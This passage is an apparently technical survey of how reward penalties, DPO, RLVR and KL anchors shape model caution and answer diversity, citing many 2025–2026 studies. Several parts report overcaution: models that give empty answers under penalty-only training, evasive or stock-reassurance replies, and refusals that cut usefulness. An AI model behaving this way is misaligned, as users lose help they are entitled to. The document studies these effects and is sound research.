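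Their reward model produces text instead of a number. It learns to rewrite a rejected answer as the preferred one and to copy a preferred answer unchanged. During reinforcement learning, it writes its own version of each answer the language model gives. Each word-piece in the language model's answer scores +1 until the two versions first differ. After that, a word-piece scores −1 if the reward model would have written something else there, and 0 otherwise.

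With this feedback, the usefulness score fell only to −4.03. With GPT-4 as judge, the model's win rate on safety against the starting model was also higher, at 81% compared with 60% for ordinary RLHF. So the refusals had greatly reduced usefulness without producing the safest model. When the team combined the word-level points into one score per answer, usefulness fell to −8.22, which suggests that much of the benefit came from scoring individual words. The results for Gemma 2B were similar.

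The team then removed the positive points and kept only the penalties. The models mostly learned to write nothing. Llama 2 gave an empty answer 86% of the time and Gemma 68.5% of the time. An empty answer loses no points, and no answer can score higher without positive points. This is the clearest case in preference training of penalties producing extreme caution, but it happened when good answers earned no points. Penalties were useful when combined with positive points, since the version with both won 56% of its comparisons with a version that had only positive points.

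OpenAI's older safety training taught the model to comply fully or refuse, depending on whether the request was classified as acceptable. That works badly for dual-use questions, where the same information can serve a student or an attacker. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a training method that grades the answer instead of the request. The model loses points for unsafe content, with larger penalties for more severe content, and earns points for safe help, such as a general explanation or a safer alternative.

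How much a penalty for harmful answers encourages refusal depends heavily on how the grader combines its helpfulness and safety scores. Suppose a refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. A general explanation scores 0.6 for helpfulness, and for safety 0.95 if the grader accepts it or 0 if it doesn't. If the grader adds the scores, refusing scores higher on average once the chance of rejection exceeds 47%. If it multiplies them, that threshold rises to 82%, because a high safety score no longer makes up for low helpfulness. Multiplication also gives an unsafe answer zero, so a scheme can be very strict about harm and still discourage evasion. OpenAI reported that safe-completion training made its models safer on dual-use questions and more helpful, and made the remaining failures less severe.

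Because human raters had favoured evasive answers, Anthropic wrote down the principles it wanted answers to follow. In Bai and colleagues' method, a model criticises and revises its own answers using these principles, and a model then judges which of two answers better fits a principle. About 183,000 of these judgments replaced the human comparisons for harmlessness, while 135,000 comparisons for helpfulness still came from humans. The paper describes the resulting assistant as "virtually never evasive" but gives no rate of evasion. The assistant usually explained its objections, and crowdworkers judged it more harmless than the versions trained on human feedback.

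Anthropic's current constitution for Claude goes further and treats unhelpfulness as a downside in its own right. It counts needless caveats and refusals over unlikely harms as faults. The low over-refusal rates of 2026 are what one would expect if such principles work, but too much else has changed since 2022 to tell how much the principles contributed.

Written principles didn't prevent blandness on their own. When Bai and colleagues trained for too long, the assistant added stock reassurance to most answers to provocative prompts, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, and so did making the judging model's verdicts less certain. When that model reasoned step by step, it nearly always gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and training on these led to more extreme answers, so the team limited them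 to between 40% and 60%.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% verdict corresponds to a score gap of 4.6 and a 60% verdict to a gap of 0.4. In this case from real preference training, smaller gaps between good and bad answers made a model less extreme, although the team judged this mostly by reading the answers. The result doesn't confirm the penalty hypothesis, because the limit shrinks the gains from good answers as much as the losses from bad ones. It therefore leaves λ roughly unchanged and acts more like a stronger KL anchor.

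## Do penalties narrow a model's range of answers or preserve it?

When training lowers the probability of a bad answer, the probability of other answers must rise by the same total amount. The model's output becomes less varied if most of that gain goes to the answer it already favoured, but stays varied if several alternatives share it. This effect comes from how an update redistributes probability, so it is separate from the incentive to play safe and can occur even when the model has no safe answer available.

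Researchers have found both outcomes. In DPO on real preference data, penalties concentrated probability on the model's most likely wording. In RLVR on mathematics, penalties preserved variety, while rewards reduced it.

### The squeezing effect in DPO

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked what DPO does to many different answers at once. They trained six small models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's human comparisons or from UltraFeedback, another public preference set. For 500 of the prompts, they repeatedly measured the log-likelihood of the chosen answer, the rejected answer, rephrased versions of both, and unrelated text. (Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a whole text, so values closer to zero mean more likely text.)

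During DPO all of these became less likely, even the chosen answers that training was supposed to encourage. Probability shifted to the word-pieces the model rated most likely. To measure this, the researchers took the word-piece with the highest probability at each point in the chosen answer. The log-likelihood of this "greedy" answer rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. For a text of 100 word-pieces, that would mean the top word-piece's typical probability rose from 32% to 53%.

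Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple classifier that a penalty always lowers the probability of the penalised option and raises that of the most likely other option. The remaining options tend to lose probability too, especially if they were already unlikely. The effect is worse when the model already puts most of its probability on a few options, and when the penalised option was already very unlikely.

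They suggest that this is why some models get stuck repeating phrases. Ren's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives two examples. One answer keeps thanking the user, and another, about calf exercises, turns into a long string of questions beginning "What if it makes you". These breakdowns occurred in small models and are much more extreme than the stock phrases people complain about in commercial chatbots.

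### Training on mistakes alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the two halves of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) separately. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only to make its right answers more likely, and another only to make its wrong answers less likely. They trained both copies on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight attempts at each problem.

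The team compared the copies by Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. To estimate it, they sampled n = 256 answers to each problem, counted the c right ones, and averaged this over all problems:

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n samples are all wrong. For example, if two of eight samples are right, Pass@1 is 25% and Pass@4 is 79%. Pass@1 measures ordinary accuracy, while Pass@256 also depends on variety, because a model that keeps making the same mistake gains nothing from more attempts.

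| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, standard method | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

On MATH, penalties alone raised Pass@1 by 12.5 percentage points without lowering Pass@256, while rewards alone lowered Pass@256 by 5.7 points. The results on AIME, a school competition, are similar but less certain because it has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3% and 43.3% is three problems.

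The researchers also tracked entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options. Entropy fell quickly in the copy trained on rewards and stayed near its starting level in the copy trained on penalties.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to the hypothesis. In that row, a wrong answer counted ten times as much as a right one, yet the model kept nearly all of its range of answers. This is not the same as λ = 10, because the model had no option to abstain.

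Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models. They also found that training on penalties alone for hundreds of steps made the model worse, whereas training on the ten-to-one mixture did not.

### The same penalty on a likely and an unlikely option

Suppose a model is choosing between four options, A to D. It first computes a raw score for each, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If training takes a step of size one down the log-likelihood of option j, the logits change by

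$$\Delta z_i=\begin{cases}p_i-1 & \text{if } i=j\\ p_i & \text{if } i\neq j\end{cases}$$

Every option except the penalised one gets a push equal to its own probability, so the biggest push goes to whichever is furthest ahead.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| After penalising D | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| After penalising A | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

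Penalising D lowers its probability by less than 0.01 but raises A's by 0.09. Almost all of A's gain comes from B and C, which nobody had judged to be bad. Two more penalties on D would raise A to 0.88, even though D's probability is already close to zero. Penalising A instead makes the probabilities more even.

This can explain why the two studies disagree. Ren and Sutherland used off-policy training, in which people or other models wrote the answers in advance. The model would rarely write many of these answers itself, so the rejected ones tend to resemble D. Zhu and colleagues used on-policy training, in which the model learns from answers it has just produced. It produces A 60 times as often as D, so if both are wrong, A gets 60 times as many penalties.

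Penalising even a fairly likely option can cause squeezing. Penalising B would raise A to 0.79, a bigger jump than penalising D causes. On-policy training avoids squeezing because it penalises each option in proportion to how often the model picks it. If all four options were wrong, the average change in every logit would be zero, because the penalties on A would offset those on B, C and D. That fits the nearly constant entropy in the copy trained on penalties alone.

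It is still unclear why the two copies learned different things. Only the differences between scores matter, so a reward of 1 for right answers and a penalty of 1 for wrong ones are the same objective. With unlimited samples and tiny training steps, both copies should have learned the same thing.

The difference therefore has to come from practical details of training, such as the small number of samples and the size of the steps. If A and B are both right and the model samples A, rewarding A raises it to 0.73 and cuts B to 0.16. Penalising C, the wrong answer, raises A by about as much, to 0.74, but leaves B at 0.22, because more of A's gain comes from C. Over many steps, a model trained on rewards could lose B through bad luck in sampling. Zhu and colleagues had to switch off the usual subtraction of the average reward in these runs, since it would have left nothing to learn from. Their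 result is thus about how training carries out its updates, and is little evidence of which behaviour a scoring rule encourages.

### Testing the explanation on individual word-pieces

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this more directly. They trained a model on both right and wrong answers, but made the updates five times stronger or weaker for the 20% of word-pieces that the model considered most likely, or for the 20% it considered least likely. Strengthening the updates had these effects on entropy:

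| | Likely word-pieces | Unlikely word-pieces |
|---|---|---|
| In right answers (rewarded) | Falls faster | Rises |
| In wrong answers (penalised) | Rises | Falls |

The bottom row matches the four-option example. The top row helps explain why rewards narrowed the output in the mathematics experiment, since the right answers a model generates consist mostly of word-pieces it was already likely to produce.

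One result from Tang and colleagues fits less well. Entropy fell faster when they strengthened penalties at points where the model was nearly certain what to write next, even though the word-pieces it writes at such points are usually likely. They suggest that the model quickly drops these confident mistakes and becomes surer of what remains.

They also scaled the updates for whole answers, by factors from 0.2 to 5. Heavier penalties led to higher entropy, longer answers and slower learning, and the model did best on new problems when penalties counted twice as much as rewards. They scaled the updates after normalising the rewards, so the normalisation couldn't cancel the difference. They describe the model under very heavy penalties as overly cautious, but it had no way to abstain, and the effect they report is slower learning.

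Penalties alone worked less well for Tang and colleagues than for Zhu and colleagues. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, penalties only matched ordinary training when the model had 32 attempts. They damaged the reasoning of a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. In Qwen3-8B-Base, they kept moving probability away from likely tokens until the model wrote garbled characters. High entropy can therefore reflect noise, and doesn't by itself show that a model has more good answers.

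The team then used the pattern in the table to design a training method. Early in training, the method strengthens the penalties for likely word-pieces and the rewards for unlikely ones. Across five reasoning tests, models trained this way scored an average of 3.3 to 4.6 percentage points higher, depending on the model, than those trained with the standard method the team had modified.

### Open-ended medical questions

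Patients' questions seldom have a single correct answer, so they resemble ordinary chatbot use more than mathematics problems do. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on two Chinese collections of such questions, one on urology and one on medicine in general. The reward combined the answer's format, its similarity to a reference answer in wording and meaning, and a language model's rating of the reasoning. Qwen3-8B answered each question four times. Answers that scored at least the average of the four counted as good, and the rest as bad.

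The researchers varied the weight of good or bad answers from 0.05 to 5. Entropy again fell when good answers outweighed bad ones. When good answers had a weight of 5, entropy dropped almost to zero and the answers became very short. When bad answers had a weight of 5, reward was highest but training became unstable. On the urology questions, the answers were most similar to the references when bad answers counted five times as much as good ones.

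That ratio didn't stand out on the general questions, where a language model rated the answers 0.54 out of 1 after training on penalties alone and 0.78 after training on rewards alone. Relying heavily on penalties can therefore make answers worse even if it keeps entropy high.

Zeng and colleagues say that penalties made the answers more diverse, but they infer this from entropy and from similarity to the references. Their figures also allow a more direct check, because the best of eight answers should be much better than a single one if a model's answers vary a lot. On the urology questions, going from one answer to the best of eight raised the similarity in wording from 0.293 to 0.327 for the model trained on rewards and from 0.327 to 0.361 for the one trained on penalties. Both gained 0.034, which is no sign that penalties made whole answers more varied. The differences are also small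 compared with the noise, since the paper gives both 0.312 and 0.301 for the equally weighted method.

### Why the reward in a DPO pair doesn't cancel the penalty

Each DPO update rewards the chosen answer and penalises the rejected one. Ren shows that this prevents squeezing when the reward and penalty apply to the same choice among options. The terms that favour the leading option cancel, and the chosen option's logit rises by one while the rejected option's falls by one. In the four-option example, rewarding C while penalising D raises C to 0.31 and lowers A to 0.49.

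But two written answers share word choices only until they differ. If one starts "I think" and the other "I don't believe", the model picks every later word in a different context. The penalty then affects one set of choices and the reward another, so the penalty and reward no longer cancel.

Ren tested this in a toy language of 16 words, where a model predicts each word from the one before. Rewarding random sequences spread the model's predictions more evenly across the words, but rewarding some and penalising equally many others concentrated its predictions on fewer words, so the penalties had the stronger effect. Rewards had a spreading effect in this test because the sequences were random, not ones the model already gave high probability, which fits what Tang and colleagues found for unlikely word-pieces.

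Squeezing also helps explain likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes the chosen answer less likely. DPO trains only for a wider gap between the two answers' likelihoods, so it can succeed while both fall, as long as the rejected answer's falls further. Ren and Sutherland tried to prevent this by first running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer so unlikely when the penalties began. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT rated the resulting model's answers better than an ordinary model's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60%.

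Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, found that this preparation did not stop the chosen answers from falling. They suggest weakening the penalty once a rejected answer has become unlikely. Their method multiplies the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by

$$g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.10)\big)$$

where s is the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the answer's word-pieces. At s = 0.20 the penalty keeps 99% of its strength, and at s = 0.05 only about 8%. The table shows how log-likelihoods changed when they trained Pythia-410M, a very small model, on Anthropic's comparisons.

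| Training | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers | Gap between chosen and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | +14.5 |
| SFT on both answers, then DPO | −12.2 | −20.3 | +8.9 |
| DPO with weakened penalties | +1.2 | −1.4 | +8.5 |

Ordinary DPO best separated the chosen answer from the rejected one, but it made everything else the model might have written much less likely. With weakened penalties, the chosen answers became more likely in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Answers from models trained with weakened penalties also won all 32 comparisons judged by language models, with win rates from 52% to 69%, although each comparison used only 30 prompts.

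On the same comparisons, ordinary DPO lowered the chosen answers by 6.2 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, which is about the same size. Squeezing therefore depends on the model and data. Neither team sampled many answers to the same prompt to see how much they varied.

A milder form of displacement occurs in on-policy training. Ren took 40 mathematics questions and compared one ordinary update with one that left out the wrong answers. For most questions, the right answers gained more probability when the wrong ones were left out, partly because a wrong answer usually contains many correct steps. In Ren's example, the model uses a correct method to count the odd primes below 30 but gets eight instead of nine, and training penalises the correct steps along with the mistake. Sparing the steps that resemble those in right answers reduced the displacement and improved results on mathematics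 tests.

KTO, the training loss with separate weights for good and bad examples, is partly based on prospect theory, which holds that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Varying those weights would be an obvious way to test the hypothesis in preference training, but none of the studies here did so. Ren notes that models trained with KTO have given repetitive, template-like answers, especially when training was too aggressive or the data lacked variety. This doesn't show that the weight on bad examples was responsible. If the explanation above is right, the effect of that weight should also depend on how likely the model was to produce the bad examples to begin with.

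### From mathematics to prose

Pass@k counts variety only when it leads to a right answer. That makes sense for mathematics, where a second method can succeed after the first has failed. An essay has no right answer to check, and a model could write 16 essays in different words that all make the same argument. Entropy has a similar limitation because it measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over the next word-piece, not how varied its ideas are.

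A rejected answer in preference training also differs from a wrong answer in mathematics, which the model should stop giving. Ren and Sutherland point out that both answers in a preference pair are often reasonable. Penalising the weaker of two good essays makes the model less likely to write something a reader might have liked, even if the freed probability spreads evenly.

Zhu and colleagues note that training on wrong answers to a mathematical problem stops changing the model on that problem once it no longer makes mistakes. With a reward model, by contrast, developers often subtract the batch's average score, so some answers are penalised however good they all are. Zhu and colleagues give this dependence on the batch as one reason their clean split into rewards and penalties doesn't carry over to training with reward models.

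The mathematics results show that penalties needn't make a model's answers uniform, even when they count ten times as much as rewards. Researchers could use DPO to test whether squeezing makes prose uniform. They could train two copies of the same SFT model, to rule out differences from earlier training, on the same prompts and chosen answers. One copy's rejected answers would come from the model itself, and the other's from sources whose style the model rarely uses. If squeezing does make prose uniform, the second copy's essays should resemble one another more than the first copy's do.

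## What else makes trained models less varied?

Some models lose most of their variety before any penalty applies, during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which doesn't score the model's own answers. Preference training also narrows a model's answers in ways that would reduce variety just as much if good and bad answers counted equally.

### Following one model through its training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traced losses of diversity in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. The researchers gave 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and disputed questions, to 13 versions with 7 billion parameters each. Each version answered every prompt 16 times. A separate model converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the main measure of diversity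 was the average distance between these lists.

The Think version went through SFT on 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and then DPO and RLVR. The Instruct version started from Think's SFT version and went through more SFT on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, followed by its own DPO and RLVR. The RL-Zero version went through RLVR directly from the base model, which had only been pretrained. The table shows diversity after each stage as a percentage of the base model's.

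| Route | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT version, which had already lost 62% of its diversity after training on examples from two related models. Further SFT on examples from more sources reduced the loss to 38%. The two sets of examples also differed in other ways, so the number of sources may not fully explain these changes.

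DPO, which does penalise rejected answers, reduced variety by another 23 points in Instruct but only 4 in Think. Karouzos and colleagues believe Think had little variety left to lose. The squeezing effect could explain some of Instruct's loss, but they didn't test for it.

RL-Zero kept most of its variety even though RLVR lowers the probability of wrong answers and this version had no KL anchor. That is some evidence against penalties as a general cause of uniformity. But RL-Zero also improved the least. It solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think, and a judging model preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. Its storytelling hardly differed from the base model's, so it is unsurprising that its stories were as varied.

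A second study, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), also points to SFT. Two older open model families wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts at every stage of training, and the study measured how well the other family's base model could predict each next word-piece. Zephyr's stories were 25% less surprising than its base model's after SFT and 24% less surprising after DPO. For OLMo-2, the figures were 9% and 7%. In both families, almost all of the change came with SFT. This measure differs from the one used on Olmo 3, because predictable stories can still differ from one another.

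### Fewer mistakes or fewer kinds of good answer?

If a model used to make eight different mistakes in 16 attempts and now makes none, its answers have become less diverse and nobody has lost anything. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity twice on the tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 answers ($D_a$) and once over the right ones only ($D_c$). The share of the loss that reflects narrowing among right answers is

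$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}}-D_c^{\text{trained}}}{D_a^{\text{base}}-D_a^{\text{trained}}}$$

If diversity fell by 0.20 over all answers and by 0.12 among the right ones, for example, this share would be 60%.

Acceptable answers that the trained model no longer gives made up 83% of the lost variety on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another. So in programming, most of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. The figure below 10% may be too low, because a measure designed for code showed that Think's correct programs had very similar structures.

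The loss of variety was large for stories, even though stories can't be right or wrong. The researchers calculated an effective number of different answers out of 16, which is 1 if all the answers are the same and 16 if they have nothing in common. For stories, it fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in both Think and Instruct. A judging model still preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. It compared only two stories at a time, so its judgments couldn't take into account whether a model's other stories had much the same plot. Raters in preference training have the same limitation.

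The word sequences in Think's stories became much more varied, with their diversity score rising from 0.23 to 0.80, while the stories' diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who measured only the wording would have concluded that training made the stories more diverse.

Karouzos and colleagues also checked whether Think's answers were less varied because it reasons before answering. Suppressing the reasoning made many answers worse and restored almost no variety, except for a little in stories.

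### Blaming the wrong training method

Many people first heard of mode collapse in language models from *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a blog post by the pseudonymous Janus (2022). The post described text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. When asked whether bugs are real, the model nearly always replied that there was no one answer, and it often ended by saying that the individual must decide. When Janus changed a few words partway through a reply, the model usually still gave almost the same ending. It also strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random number between 0 and 100.

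In the original post, Janus blamed RLHF, as did many readers. Janus added a correction after several credible sources said that OpenAI hadn't trained this model with RLHF. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up from the AI safety company Conjecture, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated answers. The follow-up also tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found no such preference for 97.

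This mistake matters for the penalty hypothesis because the collapsed answer about bugs was a hedge. Fine-tuning on highly rated answers leaves out the bad ones without directly lowering their probability, so a disastrous answer is treated the same as a mediocre one that just missed the cut. If the account of the training is right, a stock hedge became this model's default without any harsh penalty, although raters may still have chosen the examples partly for their caution.

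The follow-up doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause of reduced variety, as its authors acknowledge. They tested only a few prompts and mostly looked at the probabilities for a single number. One commenter had found text-davinci-003 much harder to steer than its predecessor when writing poetry, and pointed out that a model can end every story with a wedding even if its wording varies quite a lot.

The next year, Kirk and colleagues made a more careful comparison and found that RLHF reduced the variety of summaries. By some measures, the RLHF model's answers to different prompts were also more alike. Because the comparison was with the SFT model rather than the base model, it couldn't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

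### Raters who like familiar text

Why would preference training narrow the answers further? One reason may be that people like text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They model the reward that training learns from such people as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The middle term adds reward for answers that are likely under the starting model, and α sets how strong this bias is.

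To test for it, they used HelpSteer, a public set of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They picked 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the more predictable answer was rated more helpful. It tended to be, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model to measure predictability and 0.65 using another (each ±0.07). But the more predictable of two equally correct answers may also have been clearer or better organised, in which case part of α reflects real quality.

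With this reward, the exact solution under the KL anchor becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which makes likely answers even more likely relative to unlikely ones. Suppose a model knows four equally funny jokes about coffee and tells them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.05, γ is 3, and the shares become 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. If α is 0.5, the model tells the first joke 96% of the time. This happens because the raters slightly prefer the familiar joke, not because they dislike the other three.

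The measured values of α can't be used directly in this formula. Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-likelihood per word-piece, but the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. For an answer of 200 word-pieces, a measured α of 0.57 becomes only about 0.003 in the formula. The test is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Their remedy needs no training. The user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, instead of one joke. This helps because the most likely reply to a request for a whole distribution is a spread of different jokes, rather than the single most likely joke. When asked directly for a story about a bear, a model kept starting with an old bear ambling through a forest, usually in the morning mist, but with the new prompt one of its bears was a tax accountant in Seattle. In creative writing, the method raised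 diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary prompting and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the model to name a US state. With ordinary prompting, it answered California 95% of the time. With the new prompt, the probabilities it wrote out roughly matched how often each state appears in a large collection of pretraining text. So a model can keep much of its variety after preference training, even if ordinary prompting doesn't reveal it. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that no change made when the model is used can solve the problem alone, but the only such change they had tried was switching off the reasoning.

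Typicality bias could grow with each round of training if language models did the judging, since each round might make the judge favor conventional text more. Nik Khah and Bahreini found little sign of this. They had models from each stage of training choose the better of two stories, and training raised the preference for the more predictable story by less than one percentage point. Their data can't rule out a rise of nearly three points on an average pair, and the judges had only about 7 billion parameters.

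### Small preferences and weak anchors

The typicality formula depends on β, the weight of the KL anchor, and so does nearly everything else about a trained model's variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show this by comparing any two answers under the exact solution:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

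The first term on the right measures how much more likely one answer was than the other before training. The second is the difference in their rewards, divided by β. If two answers start equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, at β = 0.1 it ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, it ends up about $10^{43}$ times as likely, so perfect training would leave practically a single answer.

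If two answers earn equal rewards, as right answers usually do in RLVR, the second term is zero and the head start remains. A model that starts out using one valid method 15 times as often as another should still do so after training, however weak the anchor.

Suppose a conventional story plot starts out 15 times as likely as an unusual one. At β = 0.05, the unusual plot needs a reward 0.135 higher to become equally likely, so raters must prefer it about 53.4% of the time. If they prefer the conventional plot by that same margin instead, it becomes 225 times as likely as the unusual one.

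GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy gives each good answer a bonus that cancels its handicap. They pick the good answer z that had the highest starting probability, and replace the reward of every good answer y with

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

Under this reward, all the good answers become equally likely at the optimum. In experiments, it made the outputs of both language models and molecule-design models more varied without making the results worse.

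They also find that reversing the direction of the KL divergence doesn't by itself protect variety. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider the choice of divergence more important, and argue that RLVR researchers have neglected other divergences that could prevent the loss of variety.

Without an anchor, there is another route to collapse. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that when training simply maximises the average reward, the balance between answers i and j changes over time as

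$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Two right answers have the same advantage, but the more common one gets the larger push because the model samples it more often. Suppose a model gives one right answer 60% of the time, another 30% of the time and a wrong answer 10% of the time. By the time errors have fallen to 1%, the ratio between the two right answers has grown from 2 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

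A KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, can prevent the eventual collapse that Sinha and colleagues call inevitable. With the penalty, the exact solution keeps equally rewarded answers in their starting ratio. Even without the penalty, variety can decline slowly. Olmo 3's RLVR stages had no KL penalty, and RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. The coding version of RL-Zero, which learned from whether programs passed their tests, kept 88%.

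### Amplifying the majority

When raters disagree because their tastes differ, the KL-anchored objective turns a majority into something close to unanimity. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive this from the Bradley-Terry formula. If a share p of raters prefers one of two answers, the optimal model produces each answer in proportion to

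$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$$

with 1 − p in place of p for the less popular answer. They put the usual range of β in preference training at 0.01 to 0.1, so the shares are raised to at least the tenth power. The table shows how often the model would give the more popular of two answers that started out equally likely.

| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
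| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 1 the model's answers match the raters' preferences, but such a strong anchor leaves little room for improvement. Slocum and colleagues point out that the KL anchor really does two jobs, because it combines two quantities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})-H(\pi)$$

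The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is high when the model writes things its starting version found unlikely. The other part, $H(\pi)$, is the model's entropy. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight, η, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r]+\eta H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The optimal model then produces each answer $y$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\eta}\,p^{1/\eta}$. Ordinary RLHF is the special case η = β. Setting η to 1 reproduces the raters' split and still allows a small β.

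The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Anthropic's comparisons and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. After ordinary DPO, the doctor often had the same name and the same relationship to the patient. With η at twice β, the stories varied more. Raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities of the next word-piece when the model generates text, also added variety but soon filled the stories with garbled text.

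The method worked best with η between β and 1, possibly because some disagreement between raters is noise. In Anthropic's comparisons, raters disagree 37% of the time, and researchers attribute much of this to random error. Amplifying the majority preference then corrects individual mistakes, as a vote would. But it does harm when the minority has a different but reasonable taste, and the two cases look the same in the training data.

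In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to take one side of disagreements about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. After SFT on a small fraction of the data, the models took that side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics not covered in training. RLHF and DPO had the same effect, which grew with more training or a weaker anchor.

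Instructions to argue from the other side also worked less and less well. In most failures, the model could no longer tell which answer belonged to the side it had to represent. Dierking and colleagues then trained the models further on that recognition task alone, which restored much of their ability to switch sides while mostly leaving the default opinion in place. The experiment's training was more extreme than a commercial chatbot's, but the results suggest that prompts like Zhang and colleagues' will recover less variety from a model after heavier training.

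### Models that vary too much

Not every trained model is less varied than people. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares the output of four small models from Google and Alibaba with people's survey answers and programs. It calculates the chance that two answers picked at random from a group match. The ratio R is the model's chance divided by the human chance. If people split evenly between two options, two of them agree half the time, so a model that always picks the same option has R = 2. An R below 1 means the model varies more than people do.

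On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to the human level. For programs, which the team compared by structure rather than by exact match, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both of Alibaba's Qwen models varied more than human programmers. Some of this extra variety may be mistakes, since the human programs had all passed their tests while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

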